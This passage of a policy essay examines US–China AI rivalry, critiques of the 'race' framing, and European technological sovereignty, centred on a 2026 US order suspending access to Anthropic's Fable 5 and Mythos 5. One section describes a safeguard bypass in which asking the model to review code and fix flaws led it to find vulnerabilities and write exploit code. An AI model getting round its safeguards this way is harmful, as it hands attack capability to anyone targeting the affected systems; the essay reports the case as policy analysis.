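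The Chinese objection to a joint slowdown is easy to understand. If both countries stopped improving their models tomorrow, American developers would keep their lead for as long as the halt lasted, and export controls would still be limiting Chinese companies when it ended. Chinese officials would ask the question Lee poses: if Washington wants help with frontier safety while it restricts China's access to frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Slower development would protect Chinese people too, whoever is ahead, if AI is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, but most Chinese officials have given no sign that they agree with him.

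Xi has since accepted a narrower form of human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Xi and Trump had agreed in November that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put the agreement in a written statement.

### Disagreements among Chinese experts

Amodei and Altman published new essays on 30 November, and Chinese experts responded within days at a forum in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University in Beijing and the National University of Singapore hosted the forum (谢, 2026, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*). The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, describes three positions.

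Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount." He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where innovation continues under strict safety rules, and asked for mandatory reporting of incidents.

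Xue Lan, who runs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and chaired the discussion, was more worried. He warned that the companies building the strongest models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits set for it. According to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, he also thinks that AI has already begun to improve itself. Xue is one of several Chinese scientists and scholars who take loss of control seriously. He and the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin co-wrote a 2024 *Science* article with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, warning that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI.

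Xue's warning is a serious problem for Gao's proposal, because regulators cannot restrict only the dangerous systems if the developers themselves cannot tell which ones are dangerous. Gong's comparison to aviation also implies stricter regulation than he may have intended, since aviation authorities certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. Tegmark cites aircraft for that reason. If China applied aviation rules to frontier models, the result might amount to a slowdown in their development.

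China has separate rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, but no comprehensive AI law yet. In May 2026 the government confirmed that it was speeding up work on one. That law will be better evidence of which of these experts the government listens to than their remarks at conferences.

### A Chinese organisation for global rules

Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. China followed it with a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, a few days after the United States published its own plan, "Winning the Race". In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, Emmie Hine, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Center, finds the Chinese plan less specific than the American one. But it calls for helping developing countries to build and govern AI, coordinating regulation and creating a safety framework, with the United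 Nations at the centre. She thinks this left the United States with a choice between taking part and looking obstructive.

In the same month, China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Brazil and Ethiopia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it, so nine more countries have apparently joined since July. The organisation was still preparing to become fully operational when China ratified the agreement.

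China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape technology governance outside the United Nations. Chinese officials would dispute this, because members have promised to uphold the UN Charter and because António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. He told the conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not be left to govern AI. Still, WAICO is a separate body based in Shanghai, and China will have more influence in it than it has at the UN.

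China is the only major developer of frontier models among WAICO's named founders. WAICO could become a useful place to train officials, agree on technical standards and sell Chinese systems, but its members could not slow frontier development on their own.

China reaches a broader audience through older bodies such as the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group, which includes the United States, but it has to accept blander language. It hosted an APEC forum on AI in Chengdu on 24 July. The joint statement from APEC (2026) praises market-oriented policies and supports open-source models with strong safeguards, but almost all of its provisions only "encourage" action.

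### Is China the cooperative party?

Chinese diplomats contrast China's openness with American restrictions. In November 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, urged countries not to form closed blocs around AI, according to UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*. In his July speech, Xi said China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, set up AI centres with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system called MAZU. Chinese companies also publish strong models that anyone can use.

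A poor country on a cyclone-prone coast may benefit more from MAZU than from American speeches about democratic values. But China's offers are small. Its 5,000 training places over five years come to 1,000 a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 countries in the G77, the main grouping of developing states. The offers also create customers for Chinese technology, which is the purpose of the American exports programme too.

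China is much less open with goods and technology that other countries cannot easily replace. Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for robots, hard drives and chip-making equipment, are its strongest chokepoint. Hine puts China's share at about 70% of mining and 90% of processing. Beijing banned the export of technology for extracting and separating rare earths in December 2023, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals. That summer it agreed to ease the restrictions in a deal that also let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again.

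In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry announced much wider rules, under which some foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export goods made outside China with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. American chip controls reach into third countries in much the same way, and Beijing had condemned them for years. The ministry suspended the new rules for a year that November as part of a truce with Washington. Restricting a critical supply in this way is a form of competition, even if, as the policy's defenders can fairly say, China was responding to earlier American controls.

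Information is the other exception. The APEC statement commits its signatories to easing the flow of data across borders, yet Chinese law requires companies to pass a security review before they send "important data" abroad. Xi asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", while his minister of state security treats ideological stability as a matter of national security. Hine adds that the humanity China promises to benefit does not seem to include its domestic critics, or the Uighurs, whom the state monitors and detains with the help of AI.

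So China cooperates readily in spreading AI, where it gains markets and friends, and reluctantly in anything that would let outsiders limit or inspect what it does. The United States under Trump is no more willing to accept outside limits, so China can look cooperative by comparison without giving much up. Gong's proposals would test both governments without asking much of them. He wants Beijing and Washington to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report to the other. The two governments announced a notification mechanism after Trump and Xi met in September, but by early December it was unclear whether the mechanism was working.

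## Is "race" an accurate description, and what does using it do?

Many Americans say that China is racing the United States in AI, which is an odd description because China's leaders put most of their effort into using AI widely. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration opened its AI Action Plan by declaring a race for "global dominance". Some critics think this description is wrong, and others think it does harm whether or not it is accurate.

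### What makes a contest a race

A race in the ordinary sense meets four conditions. The competitors share a goal, there is a finish line, the first to cross it wins something large that the others don't get, and each competitor speeds up when a rival gets closer. The contest to put a person on the Moon met all four. Both the Americans and the Soviets wanted to do it, the landing in 1969 settled the matter, most of the prestige went to the winner, and each space programme had grown in response to the other. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the Action Plan's promise to win "just like we won the space race".

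Other contests share some of these features.

| Contest | Shared goal | Finish line | Large prize for being first | Competitors speed up in response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Arms race | yes, military strength | no | only if the leader can use its lead in time | yes |
| Commercial competition | yes, customers | no | sometimes | often |
| Rivalry | not necessarily | no | not necessarily | sometimes |

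The label matters because each one suggests a different policy. If AI development is a race, countries should move as fast as possible, since coming second is worth little. If it is an arms race, they may do better to negotiate, because both sides can spend heavily and end up no safer. If it is commercial competition, governments can regulate it, as they routinely do in other industries.

### Do the United States and China fit?

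The US and Chinese governments share a goal only in the loose sense that both want to lead the world in AI. Beijing is mainly pursuing adoption, and even in Washington, reaching AGI first is not settled policy. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who wants to measure success by market share, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the rhetoric had shifted towards a race but that no race to AGI had begun.

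Colin Kahl of Stanford University rejects the idea of a single contest in his Foreign Affairs article on the "myth" of the race. He describes separate competitions over frontier models, computing infrastructure, global standards and AI in physical systems such as robots and weapons. American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10%, but Chinese firms could still lead in spreading cheaper AI abroad and putting it into factories. He expects an "asymmetric" world in which each country leads in some areas. A few months earlier, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, kept the word "race" but counted at least five, including one to innovate and another to bring AI into national security organisations. *The Great AI Game*, from Austria's oiip, counts two contests with different rules.

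None of these contests has an agreed finish line. The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, sees no "shiny medal for first place". Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win a military contest permanently only by using its lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten annihilation. They think officials who mean this should say so.

The best candidate for a finish line in the AI race is the self-improving AI that Aschenbrenner expects. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would decide the race, because extra computing power has brought diminishing returns and the leader would still need hardware and electricity. If they are wrong, the race does have a finish line, though nobody knows where it is.

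Leading in an important technology can bring large gains. A writer in Foreign Affairs (2023) notes that industrial strength helped Europeans control over 80% of the world's land by 1914, and that at the height of the Second World War Allied factories built more than 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as the Axis powers. But the wartime example shows the value of scale more than speed, since Britain industrialised first and the United States had the biggest factories in the 1940s.

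In AI, moving first can help competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but competitors could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in EUV lithography and stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, because those depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. Being first is therefore a bigger advantage in chip-making than in AI models.

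The United States and China come closest to a race in how they respond to each other. After China published its 2017 plan, American officials called for more military AI, and the Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built its reasoning model. According to Phenomenal World (2025), American chip restrictions may well have pushed Chinese companies to innovate rather than held them back. Some of this would have happened anyway, because a technology that keeps improving attracts more money even if neither country is watching the other.

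The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point to Trump's December 2025 announcement that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. They also see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. The evidence fits a rivalry in which each side sometimes speeds up because of the other. It would become a race in the full sense if self-improving AI were close and its first owner could turn it into lasting power.

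### The contest among American companies

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks there is a race to AGI, but mostly between American companies. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He and the researcher Kristy Loke made the same case in The Wire China, writing that the companies use the "spectre of Chinese AGI" as a justification.

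Even the American companies, which share the goal of building AGI, define it differently. OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Google's definition is about imitating the cognitive abilities of the human brain. One company could therefore claim to have won the race and another could reasonably disagree.

AI companies also invest as if the prize for being first were enormous. Arbel and Tokson are sceptical, because AI products have few network effects (which make a product more useful as more people join, as with telephones) and the leading laboratories swap places on public rankings almost monthly. A senior Google engineer argued in an internal memo titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI" that neither company had a durable defence against competitors. Companies can still be racing even if the prize turns out to be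 small.

The companies react to each other. Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but eight years later he firmly supported winning it, as Paul Triolo notes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. His call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down together is what we would expect from someone who thinks he is in a race and is afraid to stop alone.

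Ó hÉigeartaigh's version therefore fits better, though it leaves out some competitors. DeepSeek's founder also says he wants AGI, and Chinese and American laboratories study each other's releases closely. The Chinese laboratories have much less money. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had raised around $2 billion by spring 2026, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The most accurate description is probably a race among a handful of companies, most of them American, which two governments alternately support and restrict.

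### How the idea took hold in Washington

Critics also claim that the idea of a race has lasted because it is useful to the people who promote it. Judging that claim requires evidence about lobbying in Washington rather than about China.

Transformer traces the idea of an AI race to the reaction to China's 2017 plan. The consultancy Booz Allen and CSIS sponsored an article in The Atlantic that described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". The same year, according to the New Yorker, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

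Others used the argument to resist regulation. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal in 2018, he told them that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence contractors used the argument mainly to seek funding. Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

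The Biden administration's chip controls had a different origin. Triolo traces them partly to researchers who worried about the misuse of advanced AI and wanted to govern computing power in general, before the focus narrowed to China. Several former officials of CSET, which helped develop these ideas, took jobs in the White House and the Commerce Department. Triolo estimates that the controls cost the chip industry and its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. So the race idea has hurt some technology companies and helped others. Nvidia responded with its own version of the race, in which America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world.

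Under Trump, AI companies have mostly used the idea of a race to ask for lighter rules and more support. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with China as a reason for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has documented similar arguments against antitrust and privacy rules. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

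Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET. Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his views. But most of the statements the article collects are public, so anyone can check them.

### Did the argument change any laws?

It is much easier to show that companies used the race argument than that it worked. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his published reasons concerned how it selected the models to regulate.

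In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The leader of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China". The House passed it in May, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which included safety reporting requirements. David Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 model proved Trump right, because the order had held American companies back with no regard for whether China would do the same. R1 came out on the day of the revocation, so Sacks was justifying a decision that Trump had already made.

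Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Senate vote suggests this is an exaggeration.

Influence may be easier to find in how legislators talk. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) coded testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 for recurring ideas. One, which she calls AI nationalism, is the belief that American companies' AI promotes the country's values and interests. Nvidia's William Dally asked senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the core values of the Communist Party and wanted to promote AI that strengthens democracy. Leach concludes that senators took up these ideas from industry, but her examples don't establish that,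 because Coons spoke at the first hearing and Dally did not testify until the third.

There is even less evidence about how the word "race" affects public opinion. No prominent experiment seems to have compared the views on regulation of people who saw AI policy described as a race with those of people who saw it described neutrally. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of seven countries in which support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. That group includes both countries said to be racing, but the survey doesn't show whether describing AI policy as a race would change people's views.

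### Could the idea make itself true?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race exists. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) explains that people who believe they are in a fierce contest may discard ethical considerations as "impediments" and stop treating research as a shared project. A writer in Foreign Affairs (2019) feared that the perception of a race would make every country rush to deploy unsafe systems.

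Arbel and Tokson explain the mechanism through the security dilemma, a standard idea in international relations. The United States invests heavily in AI because it fears falling behind. Chinese officials can't be sure that the purpose is defensive, so they invest more. Americans then take the Chinese spending as proof that they were right to worry, and increase their own.

The direct evidence that American talk of a race changes China's behavior is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Triolo wrote that year that the arms race already looked like a self-fulfilling prophecy, citing DeepSeek's progress and Huawei's attempt to rebuild the chip supply chain. But Huawei was reacting to the loss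 of its suppliers, which would have hurt it whatever Americans called the contest. Better evidence would be a case in which Beijing changed course because of American rhetoric rather than American controls.

This claim is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the race is a fiction. Americans have been talking about a race since 2017, but Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign in October 2026 that China was racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the talk has had less effect on Beijing than the critics feared. They avoid the contradiction by treating the prophecy as a future risk.

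### Does it make both sides less safe?

Another critic, Abiri (2025), is willing to assume that the race is real. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* asks whether a country that gave up its safety rules to win would become more secure. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers down a great deal, and the country ends up safer overall.

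He doubts that any lead would last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Testers have measured lags of four to nine months, which also supports his point. A country could lose its lead within a year and take much longer to restore the safeguards it gave up.

His argument that regulation does little harm to competitiveness is weaker. He cites research on environmental rules, which generally finds small effects. But carmakers usually have years to meet an emissions standard, while a compulsory two-month wait before releasing a model would use up half of a four-month lead. How much of the lead developers lost would depend on whether they could run the safety tests while they finished the model.

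Abiri is most persuasive on overall safety. He argues that without safeguards, AI would first make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier, then help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually lead to the use of systems that nobody can control. A country that dropped its safeguards would face these dangers even if it were ahead.

American officials sometimes reason the way Abiri describes. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the armed forces that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But there is little sign that the deregulation is mutual, since China is adding AI rules. His warning applies better to the United States and the allies it presses to loosen their rules.

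### The case for keeping the word

Defenders of the word "race" can reply that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that competition between the two countries is inevitable for now, and China's 2017 plan called AI a focus of international competition before most of the American lobbying began. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further and calls Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". If Beijing does want that dominance, it will keep pursuing it even if Americans choose a milder word.

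The word "race" has also helped to change policy. The National Security Commission on AI's 2021 proposals for tighter controls on chip-making equipment and closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies shaped later decisions. A race against one opponent is easier to explain to Congress than a slow competition in half a dozen fields. But the same appeal works for almost any request, including ones that would do little to keep the United States ahead.

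Critics of the word "race" are mainly worried about its effect on American decisions, so they can agree that it doesn't control Beijing. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, but they want officials to weigh its benefits and drawbacks as they would in any other competitive industry. One way to do that is to remove the word "race" from an argument and see whether it still works. The argument for protecting model weights from theft clearly does, since a stolen model deprives its developer of an advantage however we describe the contest. OpenAI's request for looser copyright rules needs more support. The company would have to show that copyright is what holds American developers back, and that the country would lose something it couldn't recover after a short delay.

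## Europe and the United States: alliance, dependence and technological sovereignty

European governments have little prospect of winning an AI race against the United States and China. They worry more about depending on whichever country leads, even if it is an ally. Their usual answer is technological sovereignty, meaning that a state can use and shape key technologies without another state being able to cut off its access.

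### Three versions of sovereignty

Politicians use "technological sovereignty" to mean three policies with very different costs. The most ambitious is full ownership, in which Europe would make every layer of the AI stack itself. Neither the United States nor China has managed this. Europe already makes the lithography machines but would have to build most of the rest.

A cheaper option is a fallback, a substitute good enough that losing American AI would hurt without being a disaster. A government with a fallback can keep buying American models, because it could refuse if Washington ever demanded something in return for continued access. The fallback doesn't have to be the best model, or even a European one. If a ministry has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and owns the chips to run it, nobody can take that copy away. But Europeans would have no say in how Chinese developers build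 the next version, and sovereignty includes shaping technology as well as using it.

Europe could also try to deter a cut-off, rather than make it harmless, by using a chokepoint of its own, most obviously ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. If Washington withheld American AI, the Dutch government could refuse export licences for the machines that future American chips depend on. This might deter a long, deliberate cut-off, but it would be little help against a sudden one, because a company can disable a model in an evening, while installed EUV machines keep printing chips as long as ASML services them. ASML also makes the light source for these machines in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against EUV production itself.

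### The case for relying on American AI

The Trump administration would rather its allies did not pursue technological sovereignty. Its AI Action Plan aims to "ensure our allies are building on American technology" (quoted in Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*), and its exports programme offers to sell them complete packages of AI technology.

The best argument for accepting dependence on American AI is economic. If Ding is right that power comes from using a technology widely, Europe should buy the strongest models available and spend its money on teaching people to use them. Many European air forces already fly American fighters on similar reasoning. American companies also want foreign customers, which gives Washington a commercial reason to keep the service running. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen made a milder version of this argument when she told G7 leaders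 that the two sides have "complementary strengths", meaning American frontier models and Europe's growing community of innovators (The National, 2026).

In June 2026 the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, the US-led alliance to secure supply chains for AI chips and critical minerals. Such cooperation assumes that allies can count on access, an assumption that was first seriously tested that month.

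### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations that defend against cyberattacks. According to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, Anthropic had already given access to Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water. They used it to search their own systems for weaknesses.

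On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order applied according to nationality, not location. In principle, an American in Paris could have kept using Fable 5 while a French engineer in San Francisco could not. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

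The export-control order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

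### Why Washington did it

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its statement on the day of the order, the company said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws. Fable 5 found several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

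Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the order denied Germans and Canadians a capability that a Chinese company already supplied.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and said the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic had shown her the report, so she isn't wholly independent either.

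Other observers suspected broader motives. Reed Albergotti of Semafor raised the possibility of political retribution for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026), Albergotti also pointed out that applying the same rule to every laboratory would make frontier models unprofitable, and perhaps illegal to develop, because so many of the people who build them are foreign. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that Washington also wanted to stop Chinese developers from distilling the models. The Amazon report explains the timing better than either theory, though officials could have had more than one reason.

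### The argument at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models, mainly to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

President Macron of France said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction (Newsday, 2026). He also appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). He promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down.

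The Commission took a softer line. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted that powerful AI might justify restrictions but objected to discrimination against friends. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," he said. This position asks Washington to exempt Europe but still lets Washington decide who is exempt. A country can lose trusted partner status as quickly as it lost access to Fable 5. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, wanted Europe to cooperate with the United States and Canada "from a position of strength", which would first require a fallback.

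At the leaders' lunch on 17 June, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI, and Canada supported the idea, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Altman wanted an international forum to set standards for testing. Neither proposal led to a binding agreement. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

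### How the order ended

Talks between Anthropic and the US government led officials to lift the controls in stages. On 26 June they let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, eighteen days after the order, they lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also rejected more harmless programming requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, computing power for official research, and quick reports of serious misuse. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Fortune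 (2026) reported that Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. European complaints may have sped up the decision, but the known terms address only American concerns.

Macron had expected progress on access to Mythos in particular. But when Fable 5 came back, Mythos 5 was still available only to selected American organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including foreign ones. A European hospital network could therefore use Fable 5 but might have to wait for Mythos 5, which can find vulnerabilities in its software.

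Defenders of reliance can fairly say the interruption was short and hit American customers too. Washington made no demand of its allies, so the order wasn't coercion. But officials gave no notice, and on paper they treated a British nurse the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. The order shows that Washington can cut off its allies by accident or in haste. That danger is different from blackmail and calls for a somewhat different defence.

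| Policy | What Europe would need | What would have happened on 12 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full ownership | its own chips, clouds and frontier models | no interruption, though perhaps with a weaker model |
| Fallback | an adequate model on computers it controls | most work continues, but cyber defenders lose their best tool |
| Chokepoint | readiness to withhold EUV machines | the same interruption, because nobody was threatening Europe |
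| Reliance on American AI | a guarantee that binds Washington | a nineteen-day wait for Fable 5, longer for Mythos 5 |

### From access to testing

After the summer, the discussion moved from who could use American models to who could test them. At a ministerial meeting in September, France asked the other G7 countries to commit to a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. On 22 September the Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with his G7 counterparts about a similar "technology stability board", according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested modelling such a body on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system.

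The United States would not join France's G7 initiative on advanced AI safety. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that the Americans were not ready to sign a joint statement with the other six G7 countries and wanted to wait for their own assessment. An anonymous White House official called the French plan vaguely defined and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which cites Politico Europe.

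The ministers met again online on 20 October, but France could publish only a chair's statement, which does not commit the other members. The statement lists the high-level group as one option for improving coordination (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). France planned to try again in December. The United States, which rejected the French proposal, takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so France will soon have to persuade it to put the idea on the agenda.

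Even a successful group would not have given the allies a right to use any model. It might have given their experts an early look, but in September even that became less certain. The White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and some other American laboratories to let US government testers see new frontier models before sharing them with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Saillofest (2026), in *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA*. The British institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch in June. The request put Britain behind US testers, even though it has a close intelligence alliance with Washington and perhaps the most respected government testers in the world.

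France then tried a format that didn't depend on the G7. On 9 November Macron met remotely with governments and companies, and participants promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Britain, Japan and Finland took part. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the seven companies, but the announcement set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The developers also promised to provide ways to interrupt their models. European governments therefore want a way to interrupt AI, but object that in June one government controlled it.

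### The Commission's package

The Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order, so the package was not a response to Fable 5. It proposes measures to strengthen European cloud computing, AI and chip-making and to reduce dependence on large American technology companies. Its two main proposed laws are the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, often called Chips Act 2.0. The Commission also plans AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres that would give Europe its own supply of computing power.

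The Cloud and AI Development Act has four levels of assurance. Grading makes sense because a library catalogue doesn't need the same protection as a defence ministry's records, and requiring full independence everywhere would be very expensive. The most important issue is what the strictest level tests for. Keeping data in Europe would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the order bound an American company wherever its computers were. The French council similarly argues that hosting data and compute on French soil might strengthen France's hand in negotiations but would not stop an American supplier from switching off its service. A strict level would therefore have to test who can order the supplier to stop. Even a European-owned cloud would fail that test for any American model it offered.

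The money is harder to measure, because European announcements often add together public spending, national subsidies and hoped-for private investment. When von der Leyen launched InvestAI in February 2025, she promised to mobilise €200 billion, including about €150 billion from private investors. Of the total, €20 billion was for gigafactories. Similarly, the European Court of Auditors found in 2025 that the Commission was responsible for only about €4.5 billion of the €86 billion that the first Chips Act was supposed to generate by 2030. The auditors also thought Europe very unlikely to reach its goal of 20% of the world chip market by then, citing a forecast of 11.7%. Any total in the new package may also include money that the EU cannot itself pay out.

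The two proposed laws cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. The first Chips Act took about 19 months from proposal to entry into force, and at that pace these two would enter into force in early 2028. The final versions could also be weaker, since the governments disagree about how far to go and how much to spend.

The French council mainly criticises Brussels for working on supply and neglecting demand. It wants public bodies to prefer European suppliers, large industrial firms to buy from them, and rules to make switching providers easier. It also warns that new data centres in France will do little for sovereignty if American companies rent most of the capacity.

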